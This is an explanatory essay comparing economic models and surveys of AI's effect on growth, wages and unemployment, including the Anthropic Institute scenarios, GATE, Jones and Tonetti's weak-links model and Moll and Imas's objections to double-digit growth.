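In September 2026, Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues published a model at the Anthropic Institute that comes closest to common ground between the forecasting groups and academic macroeconomists. It uses an exact version of the cost-saving formula and adds investment, wages and unemployment. They run it with inputs ranging from Acemoglu's estimate to assumptions like those of the forecasting groups. The table gives the main inputs and results at the start of 2030.

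| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | – | 20 per cent | 30 per cent | 50 per cent |
| How often people use AI for them | – | 20 per cent | 40 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Fall in cost when they do | – | 26 per cent | 36 per cent | 55 per cent |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | – | 50 per cent | 75 per cent | 90 per cent |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |
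| TFP, compared with no AI | – | +0.7 per cent | +3.1 per cent | +13.4 per cent |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6 per cent | +8.3 per cent | +32.4 per cent |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0 per cent | 2.4 per cent | 5.4 per cent | 15.4 per cent |
| Workers' share of income | 60 per cent | 59.4 per cent | 56.1 per cent | 45.2 per cent |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8 per cent | 3.9 per cent | 4.6 per cent | 11.9 per cent |

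The modest scenario's inputs are almost the same as Acemoglu's, but the economy reaches them by 2030 instead of in ten years. On the yearly averages that the MIT Stone Center calculated, Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.68 points of TFP growth falls between the substantial scenario's 0.51 and the extreme scenario's 2.1. Estimates from economists who use the same formula therefore range from roughly the modest scenario to above the substantial one.

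In the substantial scenario, the simple formula gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3.2 per cent more TFP, where 0.45 is the cost saving in logarithms. GDP rises by 8.3 per cent, much more than TFP, because automated work needs machines and the capital stock grows by nearly 14 per cent. In the extreme scenario, capital grows by 56 per cent and contributes more to GDP than TFP does. The forecasting groups' main argument, that AI lets an economy buy more workers, therefore also holds in a standard academic model.

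In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 per cent because AI spreads very fast. By their account, AI performed about 1.4 per cent of the economy's work in mid-2026, and the scenario raises this to 30 per cent in three and a half years. GATE has growth above 20 per cent with about the same share of tasks automated. Much of the 15 per cent would fade after the transition, since AI in Korinek and colleagues' model affects only cognitive jobs, which employ 62 per cent of American workers.

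### Job search and unemployment

None of the forecasting groups' models described so far includes unemployment. GATE users can assume either that workers change tasks instantly or that they never do. The Anthropic Institute's model tracks workers month by month as they move between cognitive jobs (management, professional, sales and office work) and all other jobs.

As AI automates cognitive work, employers need fewer cognitive workers, while demand for builders, nurses' aides and drivers rises as the economy grows richer. In the model, cognitive wages move only halfway each year toward the level at which employers would keep everyone, so employers lay people off in the meantime. Those who lose their jobs look for both cognitive and other work, but in normal times an hour spent searching outside their own group of occupations counts for only 17 per cent as much as an hour within it, a figure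 chosen to match American data in which about one in seven people who find a job change group. The substantial scenario lowers this to 8 per cent and the extreme one to 4, on the reasoning that switching is harder when many people try it at once. Employers in the other occupations also take time to advertise new jobs.

In the extreme scenario, 17.9 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed by 2030, compared with 2.9 per cent without AI. Those who keep their jobs earn 11.5 per cent less than they would have, while wages in other occupations are a third higher because labour there is scarce. How much of the loss falls on wages rather than jobs depends on how fast pay adjusts, and economists disagree about that speed. If cognitive wages adjusted immediately, they would end up 42 per cent lower and cognitive unemployment would stay at 2.6 per cent. If cognitive wages closed only a tenth of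 the gap each year, they would be slightly higher than without AI and unemployment would reach 24 per cent.

Workers as a whole would earn almost what they would have earned without AI, because their share of income falls by a quarter while the economy grows by a third. Owners of capital would receive nearly all of the gain. How easily capital can be added matters almost as much as how fast automation proceeds. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 9 per cent below its path without AI if capital is hard to expand, and 30 per cent above that path if expanding capital is perfectly easy. Korinek and colleagues chose a value in between, partly because companies can build data centres in a year or two.

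### What the scenarios take as given

Research contributes almost nothing to these results. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 per cent by 2030. In the model, AI does not change the share of GDP spent on research, so a third more GDP means a third more research, and the benefits take decades to accumulate. New ideas also do not improve AI. Korinek and his co-authors acknowledge that their model therefore cannot produce the singularity in his earlier paper with Davidson, and say that its research effects are probably a lower bound.

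Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language summary, describes the extreme scenario as "likely driven by recursively self-improving AI systems", but the model includes the gains from self-improvement in its assumed fall in costs. Someone who wants to know whether AI will improve that quickly still has to turn to the forecasting groups or METR's economists. The labour market half of the model is firmly based on employment statistics, but the model's AI inputs for 2030 are assumptions, as they are in the models it tries to reconcile.

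The Anthropic Institute also asked 10,980 American adults for their views on those inputs. The typical respondent expected AI to match professionals at six of eight listed tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only two fifths of the work it could do. Running each person's answers through the model gives median GDP growth of 5.3 per cent in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. Three in ten respondents expected AI to save no time on work suited to it, and nearly half expected it to at least halve the time.

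The model leaves out recessions, robots and political resistance. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) gives opposition to data centres as an example of political resistance. It also reports that workers' share of American income had already fallen to a record low of 53 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. The model starts from 60 per cent, a conventional value that probably reflects a different way of measuring the share.

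Korinek told Brown that the next year or two would show how quickly AI was improving, spreading and raising productivity. GDP will be a poor guide over that period because nearly all of the difference between the model's scenarios appears after 2027. Better early evidence will be how many tasks people use AI for and how much cheaper it makes those tasks. Researchers can measure both with surveys and company records before growth changes.

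## The dispute over how far unautomated work limits growth

The elasticity of substitution between tasks determines how much output rises when AI does some of the economy's work but not all of it. Epoch AI set it at about 0.61 in its GATE model, and its researchers expect growth to surge well before full automation. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use 0.3 and expect growth to rise slowly for decades. The two groups also disagree about how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks, and this matters more than the elasticity.

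### Baumol's effect

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that productivity rises quickly in manufacturing but hardly at all in teaching or live music. Wages rise in all three because employers compete for the same workers, so lessons and concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people still want about as many lessons and concerts, a growing share of spending goes to work whose productivity barely rises, and overall growth slows.

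Suppose people spend half their money on goods and half on care, and goods then become 100 times cheaper relative to care. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, spending on goods falls to a tenth of spending on care, or about 9 per cent of the total. A further 10 per cent improvement in making goods then raises output by about 0.9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent at the start. With an elasticity of 1, spending would stay evenly split, and with an elasticity above 1, goods would take a growing share.

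Jones and Tonetti see this pattern in computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent in 2000 to 3.0 per cent. With an elasticity below 1, this share falls if computers improve faster than they take on new tasks. AI could reverse the decline by letting computers do many more kinds of work, so the past trend is weaker evidence about AI than about ordinary computers.

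### How high the ceiling is

In GATE, effective labour is an average over all tasks, with the number of workers on each task raised to the power ρ. Start with one unit of workers on every task, so that effective labour is 1, and let AI supply unlimited workers for a share f of the tasks. Because ρ is negative, an unlimited number raised to the power ρ is zero, and the automated tasks drop out of the sum. If everyone moves to the remaining tasks, each of these gets 1/(1 − f) units of workers:

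effective labour = ((1 − f) × (1/(1 − f))^ρ)^(1/ρ) = (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1)

At GATE's default ρ of −0.65, the exponent is about −2.54, so automating half of all tasks can multiply effective labour by at most 2^2.54, or about 5.8. If workers cannot move, each remaining task keeps its single unit of labour and the maximum multiplier falls to (1 − f)^(1/ρ). Workers in automated tasks add nothing in this case because those tasks already have unlimited labour.

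| Share of tasks automated | ρ = −0.65, workers move | ρ = −0.65, workers stay | ρ = −2, workers move | ρ = −2, workers stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 50 per cent | 5.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 90 per cent | 345 | 35 | 32 | 3.2 |

Output rises by less than effective labour until firms have added enough capital.

Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, finds that AI affects occupations that need similar skills, so the jobs displaced workers could most easily take are also under pressure. Few people change occupation, and wage gaps widen. The first years after a wave of automation may therefore look more like the case in which workers stay.

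### From a ceiling to a growth rate

These ceilings limit the level of output, so growth depends on how fast automation raises them, provided that capital keeps pace. If machines take over x per cent of the remaining human tasks each year and workers move freely, the ceiling rises by about

x / (1 − elasticity)

per cent a year. This is 2.5 times x at GATE's elasticity and 1.4 times x at Jones and Tonetti's. Even if no task could replace any other at all, the ceiling would rise by x, because people would crowd into fewer tasks and do more of each. For a given pace of automation, switching from Jones and Tonetti's elasticity to GATE's therefore less than doubles growth.

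The pace of automation varies much more. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses have automated about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year since 1950. In GATE's default run, the automated share of tasks rises from 10 to roughly 30 per cent in about two years, or around 12 per cent of the remaining tasks a year. For the economy to grow 30 per cent a year, businesses would have to automate about 10 per cent of the remaining tasks each year at GATE's elasticity and about 17 per cent at Jones and Tonetti's. Both rates are far above any in the historical record.

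The elasticity matters more if workers cannot move. The ceiling then rises by 1.5 times x with GATE's elasticity but by only 0.4 times x with Jones and Tonetti's.

### Where the estimates come from

Nobody has directly measured how easily all the economy's tasks replace one another, so both groups rely on studies of how easily capital replaces labour.

Epoch AI based its default elasticity of substitution on *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020), which combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. *GATE* gives that paper's long-run range for the whole economy as 0.45 to 0.87 and uses a value in between. Automating half of all tasks could multiply effective labour by at most 3.5 at the bottom of that range and by about 200 at the top.

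In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues argue that most published estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor are too high. The 3,186 estimates they collected averaged 0.9, but the average fell to 0.3 after they corrected for three problems, including journals' tendency to publish some results more readily than others.

Jones and Tonetti add that even a correct estimate of the elasticity between capital and labour overstates the elasticity between tasks. When wages rise, firms both use more machines in tasks they have already automated and automate new ones. Studies of capital and labour capture both responses, whereas the elasticity between tasks excludes the second. If this is right, GATE's default understates the bottlenecks even if the studies behind it are accurate. But the argument only gives an upper limit on the task elasticity.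 Other recent capital-labour estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite are between 0.4 and 0.7, so the task elasticity could be above or below their value of 0.3.

Past estimates may also be a poor guide to AI because they come from periods when machines became somewhat cheaper relative to workers, while AI might make some tasks thousands of times cheaper. The standard formula assumes that the elasticity stays the same over that whole range, which no data can confirm. The elasticity for the whole economy also depends on consumers, not just firms. People who could never afford a private tutor might accept an AI one, which would weaken the bottleneck in teaching, but others might pay more for human teachers as they grow richer, which would strengthen it.

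The choice of elasticity already affects estimates for existing AI. According to The Scaffold's newsletter *the work that remains*, Anthropic's usage data imply that AI adds 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth if each task counts separately. With an elasticity of 0.5, the figure falls to 0.7–0.9 points, and allowing for AI's failures lowers it to 0.6. The newsletter calls this an empirical confirmation that tasks limit one another, but Anthropic assumed the elasticity of 0.5 rather than measuring it.

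### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In their model, firms use people or machines for each task, whichever is cheaper. At the moment a firm switches to machines, the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people.

To measure past automation, they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector and judge whether firms had automated each one at various dates, because no official statistics record this. By this measure, the automated share of tasks in American private business rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. They also assume that the next tasks to be automated are, on average, those where human labour is most expensive. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation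 that machines can easily do many things that people find hard, such as chess, but struggle with many that people find easy, such as walking.

With these inputs, the productivity of machines within a task grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people. If firms had kept improving their machines but never automated anything beyond the 1950 list, the United States would have lost at least 87 per cent of its productivity growth since then. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic", and the results depend heavily on it. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the lower limit on the gap in growth rates falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

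They also ask what would happen if AI did some tasks with infinite productivity. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of GDP, and making it free and unlimited would raise GDP by about 2 per cent if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and by less if it is 0.3. Doing the same for half of all paid work, which accounts for a third of GDP, would raise GDP by only 18 per cent at an elasticity of 0.3. This calculation assumes that the people who used to do the work stay idle. If they and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks, the gain would be nearly 80 per cent.

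Jones and Tonetti's projections include a feedback loop in which output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. The first of their two projections continues the pattern of American private business since 1950, and the second assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry.

| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
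|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly productivity gain over people's | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Remaining human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Economic growth at the start | 2.0 per cent | 4.2 per cent |
| Later growth | 2.5 per cent in 2075 | Over 6 per cent in 2030, nearly 10 per cent in 2040 |
| Income per person | 13 per cent above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

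In the long run, growth depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. In the private-business run, if 3 per cent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. If the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth climbs towards 19 per cent a year. The three paths are almost identical for the next 75 years, so the paper is much weaker evidence about whether explosive growth will come than about when it might.

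Even the 19 per cent long-run growth rate is sensitive to the model's feedback strength, which is 0.95. At 0.9 the rate would be 9 per cent, and above 1 growth would explode. By Jones and Tonetti's own approximation, the strength reaches 1 if firms automate slightly more than 1.7 per cent of remaining tasks a year, almost exactly the rate they measured. A small error in ChatGPT's task histories could therefore change whether the model predicts that growth eventually explodes, although it would barely change the results for the next few decades.

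Jones and Tonetti mark their drafts as preliminary, and the results have also changed between them. In an earlier version, output was 19 per cent above trend by 2060, instead of 13 per cent. In a February 2026 talk, they said weak links could delay explosive growth by 75 years, while the computer-industry run in the March version reaches infinite income in less than half that time. By July, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reached 13 per cent by 2040.

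Jones and Tonetti suggested in the talk that a long delay might give humanity time to deal with inequality and AI's dangers. But Jones writes in his own paper that weak links may bring the risks forward even as they delay the benefits, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. For example, an AI that is superhuman only at programming could still help someone hack the financial system.

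### Whether the effect is overrated

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between the two groups to weak links. Potlogea and Ho argue that weak links are overrated. They report that GATE usually produces a large acceleration within five years even with much stricter bottlenecks than its default, but they give no figures for these runs.

The lowest ρ that GATE allows is −5, an elasticity of substitution of about 0.17. In the model's growth formula, this setting cuts growth to slightly less than half of its default value for the same pace of automation. Growth remains far above normal because it exceeds 20 per cent in the default run. This result depends on GATE's rapid automation and on workers moving freely between tasks, so it does not show that the bottlenecks are weak. If workers stayed in their old tasks, the same change in ρ would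 cut growth nearly eightfold.

The slow growth that Jones and Tonetti predict depends just as much on how fast they assume automation will proceed. The Bayesian Investor blog forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, mainly because it assumes automation will arrive earlier than Jones does. In the growth model built by Davidson and his co-authors, bottlenecks likewise do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

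*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) suggests why automation might keep pace. In its model, machines improve at a task by accumulating data from doing it. When tasks are hard to substitute, the scarce ones are the most valuable, so capital flows to the tasks where machines have the least data. Machines therefore learn those tasks fastest, and automation outweighs Baumol's effect. The model assumes that machines can learn any task from enough data, which sceptics about the last few tasks would dispute. But it accounts for the investment that bottlenecks attract, which models with a fixed pace of automation leave out.

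### Evidence that would narrow the range

Better histories of automation would help most, because they constrain both disputed numbers at once. Jones and Tonetti's accounts for the past 70 years don't fit GATE's elasticity. If that elasticity were right and firms had automated 1.7 per cent of remaining tasks a year, everything else that affects productivity, including people's ability at a given task, would have had to get worse by about 2 per cent a year. If firms had automated only half as fast, the decline would be close to zero, which is plausible. Either the elasticity is lower than Epoch AI assumes, or ChatGPT overestimated the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat their ChatGPT queries many times to estimate the error. Having human researchers classify the same tasks independently would be a stronger check, because ChatGPT may make the same mistake each time.

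Spending on programming could provide a more direct test. If AI made code ten times cheaper relative to other work, the ratio of spending on code to spending on other work would fall to about a fifth of its previous level with an elasticity of 0.3, and to about two fifths with GATE's value. With an elasticity above 1, the ratio would rise. Company accounts could show which happens, but the result might not carry over to nursing or construction.

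Records of what people do after AI takes over their tasks would show how close workers are to moving freely between tasks. The pace of automation also needs regular measurement. Jones and Tonetti found that it had already risen substantially in the software industry. If it stays near 2 per cent a year across the economy, automation would add no more than about 5 per cent a year to output at either group's elasticity. If it reaches 10 per cent and workers can move, growth would be about 15 per cent a year at Jones and Tonetti's elasticity and close to 30 per cent at GATE's.

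## What economists forecast and why many reject double-digit growth

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth over the next decade run from less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to about 30 points. Economists produced most of the low figures. They may expect weaker AI than the forecasting groups do, or expect the same AI to change the economy less.

### Fourteen estimates

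Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects 14 estimates of AI's effect on growth, published between 2023 and 2025. Twelve are below 3 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's 0.07 is the lowest, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, the International Monetary Fund (for Europe) and the European Central Bank (for the euro area) all give about 0.3 or less. Goldman Sachs expected 1.5. The highest of the twelve, 2.8, comes from Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. They assumed AI would make cognitive workers 30 per cent more productive and that these workers do 60 per cent of the economy's work, which raises output by 18 per cent over ten years. They added another point a year for faster innovation.

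The other two estimates are far higher. Korinek and Donghyun Suh estimate growth of about 18 per cent a year if AI could do all work within 20 years, and GATE gives 30 per cent by 2035. No estimate in the collection falls between 2.8 and 18 per cent.

The low estimates are not fully independent. The IMF and the European Central Bank both used Acemoglu's formula, and the IMF and Penn Wharton both used his figure of 23 per cent for the share of exposed tasks that companies will automate. Korinek co-wrote the papers behind both the 2.8 and 18 estimates, which differ mainly in their assumptions about how capable AI will become.

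People at AI companies also expect very fast growth, usually without publishing a model. Moll and Imas cite two examples from Anthropic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, says AI could push growth to 10 to 15 per cent a year, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, advises people to expect years in the 2030s in which the economy doubles. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, is more cautious. Cunningham quotes him saying that he does not predict average American growth of 30 per cent over the next ten years, because "my timelines for that kind of growth are longer".

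Cunningham concluded from the published arguments that the disagreement "is about the AI, not about the economics". If he is right, economists who assumed very capable AI should forecast very fast growth.

### A survey that held AI fixed

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the institute paid economists and AI specialists $100 an hour. Basil Halperin and Phil Trammell, who have worked with forecasting groups on models of AI and growth, helped write the resulting paper.

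Respondents forecast the American economy overall, then again for different rates of AI progress, each defined by what AI could do by the end of 2030.

| Progress | What AI can do | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Review research literature like a capable doctoral student, do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, unload dishwashers in some homes | 39 per cent |
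| Moderate | Make rapid advances in solar cells in automated laboratories, do almost all five-day freelance software jobs, drive anywhere people can | 47 per cent |
| Rapid | Surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks, finish years of research in months or days, work as a robot in any home or factory | 14 per cent |

An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The researchers told respondents that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into companies could still delay its use.

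The next table gives the groups' average probabilities and median forecasts. The participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and it was 62.6 per cent at the start of 2025.

| | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of moderate or rapid progress | 61% | 62% | 55% | 59% |
| GDP growth a year, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
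| The same, with rapid progress | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| GDP growth a year, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, with rapid progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Participation rate, 2030 | 61% | 61% | 62% | 62% |
| The same, with rapid progress | 59% | 60% | 59% | 61% |
| Participation rate, 2050 | 58% | 60% | 58% | 60% |
| The same, with rapid progress | 55% | 54% | 55% | 58% |

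The economists' overall forecast of 2.5 per cent for 2025–29 is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts the researchers compared it with, but still close to recent growth.

The fall in participation is partly demographic. Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected a rate of 59.2 per cent by 2050 even with slow AI progress, and 55 per cent with rapid progress. The institute attributes the difference, about 10 million people, to AI.

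### Capability or economic effect

Economists and AI specialists gave almost the same probability to moderate or rapid AI progress. They differed more about its effects. If progress is rapid, the median growth forecast for the late 2040s was 3.5 per cent among economists and 5.3 per cent among AI specialists. Forecasts varied more within each group than between the two groups.

The Forecasting Research Institute fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers, then used that person's probability of rapid progress to separate the rapid case from the rest. It concluded that disagreement about long-run growth and participation came mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy.

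The median forecasts for growth in the late 2040s were 2.5 per cent overall and 3.5 per cent with rapid progress, which imply about 2.3 per cent without it. A quarter of economists put the chance of rapid progress at 6.7 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 20 per cent or more. Moving from the lower figure to the higher one raises the overall growth forecast by only about 0.15 percentage points. By contrast, the typical economist's own 80 per cent range for growth after rapid progress ran from 1 to 7 per cent.

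This result limits Cunningham's claim but does not refute it. Published estimates do differ largely because they assume different AI capabilities, but the survey suggests that economists would still not come close to the forecasting groups if they assumed the same AI. In GATE, growth exceeds 20 per cent a year once AI can do about 30 per cent of tasks, whereas the median economist expects 3.5 per cent even if AI surpasses people at most tasks.

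In their written reasons, the economists mostly argued that economies absorb technology slowly. They noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others cited ageing populations, trade wars and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. Even if AI progressed rapidly, the median economist expected people to use generative AI in 24 per cent of working hours by 2030 and 62 per cent by 2050.

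The economists also seem to have pictured AI as ordinary technical progress. Assuming rapid AI progress, their median forecasts for the late 2040s were annual growth of 2.5 per cent in TFP and 4 per cent in output per unit of labour. The second rate is 1.6 times the first, which is about what a standard model gives when capital keeps pace with productivity. If digital workers could replace people throughout the economy, output per human worker would grow much faster.

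The survey has several weaknesses. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted, or 3 per cent, completed it. Just two of the 69 economists came from the group that the institute classed as well known, such as Nobel laureates. Adjusting the economists' answers for experience and region made little difference, but the researchers could not adjust for an interest in AI. They also acknowledge that respondents may have understood the scenarios differently.

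The growth questions covered only 2025–29 and 2045–49, and the institute filled in the years between with a straight line. If AI automated most work during the 2030s and growth then slowed, the survey could miss the entire surge. This is probably the survey's most serious gap for a debate about double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years.

Medians also hide a few very high forecasts. In *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), Bayesian Investor, who took part as a superforecaster, put the chance of rapid progress at 49 per cent and forecast growth of 32 per cent a year. When the institute combined the forecasts into a single distribution, it capped growth at 10 per cent to limit the influence of such answers.

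### Moll and Imas's case against double-digit growth

The macroeconomist Ben Moll and Alex Imas of Google DeepMind accept the technologists' view of AI, writing in a September 2026 essay that an explosion in capabilities is already happening. Yet they consider economic growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 per cent is a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that it is not a forecast. This is still higher than the median economist's forecast for growth under rapid AI progress.

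They suggest starting from the level of income instead of its growth rate. If Americans were twice as rich in 15 years, growth would have averaged 4.7 per cent. Growth of 16.6 per cent would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. They bet that most people, if asked how rich the country will be, would give answers that imply far lower growth than the AI companies predict. This is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it relies on intuitions that people formed during a century of 2 per cent growth. Growth of 10 per cent would roughly quadruple income in 15 years, which China has achieved, though it was catching up with richer countries.

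Moll and Imas show that a textbook growth model produces explosive growth with seemingly harmless inputs, because automation removes labour as a constraint. But they object that such models need five assumptions to hold at the same time in practice.

GATE largely assumes fast automation across the whole economy. In the model, chips cost more when they are bought quickly, but this slows the supply of AI more than its use. Like Davidson's 2023 simulation, GATE leaves out the time companies need to reorganise.

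Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* adds that automating many of a job's tasks does not automate the job. A webinar summary from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance explains that many jobs combine thinking with social and physical work, so they survive when the thinking becomes cheap. This is a good reason to expect small early gains, but a weaker reason to expect small later ones, because growth could arrive suddenly once AI could do every part of these jobs, as Trammell has argued.

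**Continued high spending on what AI produces.** As automated goods get cheaper, people may spend more of their income on things that machines do not fully produce. Imas expects much of this spending to go to what he calls the relational sector, where a person's involvement is part of what the customer values. In *What will be scarce?*, he compares the shift to the one that moved 40 per cent of American workers off farms.

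Suppose automated output grows by 30 per cent a year and relational output by 1 per cent. If people spend half their money on each, the economy grows by about 15 per cent. When relational spending reaches 90 per cent, growth falls to about 4 per cent. Growth stays below 10 per cent only if the relational share exceeds about 69 per cent.

GATE accounts for part of this objection, since the tasks AI can't do hold back growth and users can add a scarce input such as land. But the bottleneck from those tasks disappears once AI can do all of them, whereas a relational service would lose its value if a machine provided it. Erdil and Besiroglu considered this objection in 2023 and thought there were too few such services to matter. Neither side has good evidence on how much people would pay for human involvement if the alternatives were almost free.

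*From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), in The Korea Times, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. The article puts manufacturing, law and banking at about 20 per cent of the American and British economies, so doubling their productivity would raise output by only 20 per cent. Spread over ten years, that would add about 1.8 points to annual growth, bringing it close to Moll and Imas's baseline. The calculation assumes that AI does little for care, construction and hospitality. Robots as capable as those in the survey's rapid scenario would make that assumption wrong.

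None of the main forecasting models allows for a shortage of buyers or of firms willing to invest. GATE's planner consumes or invests everything the economy produces, and the model Davidson wrote with three economists has a constant saving rate. The Anthropic Institute's model includes unemployment but leaves out recessions. In a real economy, people who lose their wages may buy less, and firms that expect weak sales may not build factories. Governments could offset some of this with transfers or lower interest rates, so weak demand is a stronger reason to expect interruptions to growth than permanently slow growth.

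The forecasting models also leave out AI-driven cyberattacks that destroy economic value, although Jones has written about the danger. If growth would otherwise be 30 per cent, attacks would have to destroy about 15 per cent of output every year to bring it down to 10 per cent through direct damage alone. Fear of attacks could matter more, by making companies slower to give AI access to their systems.

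**Explosive technical progress from AI-automated research** is central to Forethought's models and to the growth model by Davidson and his co-authors. In GATE, however, growth exceeds 30 per cent with no technical progress outside AI, because the economy can keep adding digital workers and machines. Double-digit growth therefore does not strictly require explosive progress throughout the economy if automation is fast and complete enough. But without self-improving AI, automation might not advance quickly enough to meet the first assumption within 15 years.

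Moll and Imas also point out that the Anthropic Institute's model reaches double-digit growth only in its extreme scenario. But that model stops in 2030, when growth in its substantial scenario has risen to 5.4 per cent, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the 10 to 15 years they discuss.

They suggest that so many people in AI expect faster growth mainly because those people extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the whole economy. They also mention motivated reasoning and the appeal of elegant mathematics. These explanations may account for how a mistaken belief spreads, but they do not show that the expectation of faster growth is mistaken.

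### The bet and the replies

Moll and Imas have bet on a narrower claim, that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that the bet measures growth from the previous peak, so a recovery from a recession would not count. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against such growth. At those odds, betting against it is profitable on average if its probability is below 20 per cent, which is a much weaker claim than "extremely unlikely". Growth of 12 per cent in 2032 would also contradict the essay but would not lose them the bet.

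No forecasting group seems to have published a direct reply by early November 2026. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) had already answered objections about slow automation, scarce inputs and demand for human services, but weak demand and cyberattacks were not among the nine objections they considered. Moll and Imas say they are not arguing about 2080 or 2100, and Erdil expects the acceleration only after about 2045. Moll and Imas therefore disagree more with Amodei and Douglas than with Erdil about the next 15 years.

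### What the data show so far

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on aggregate American productivity appears small so far. Productivity growth has risen in recent years, but they think most of that increase predates generative AI. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026. Their work is a Federal Reserve Board staff paper and does not represent the Board's official view.

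The clearest effects come from building AI rather than using it. Investment in data centres has climbed sharply, and prices of inputs such as memory chips have risen enough to raise headline inflation. AI model developers now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 per cent relative to others. Their August 2026 update put the gap at 19 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that researchers in Denmark found a similar decline among young workers, but no strong link between the decline and employers' adoption of AI. Chivers reports in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026) that many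 economists blame rising graduate unemployment on high interest rates, but are starting to take the possibility of disruption seriously.

Most of the models would predict small effects on productivity at this stage. Korinek and his colleagues estimate that AI did about 1.4 per cent of the economy's work in mid-2026. Even if it cut the cost of that work by 55 per cent, the figure in their extreme scenario, total productivity would be less than 1 per cent higher. A gain of that size, spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT appeared, would be hard to tell apart from ordinary variation in productivity growth. Carollo and colleagues nevertheless think AI is likely to have large and persistent effects on productivity, and that growth may pick up further as firms learn to use it.
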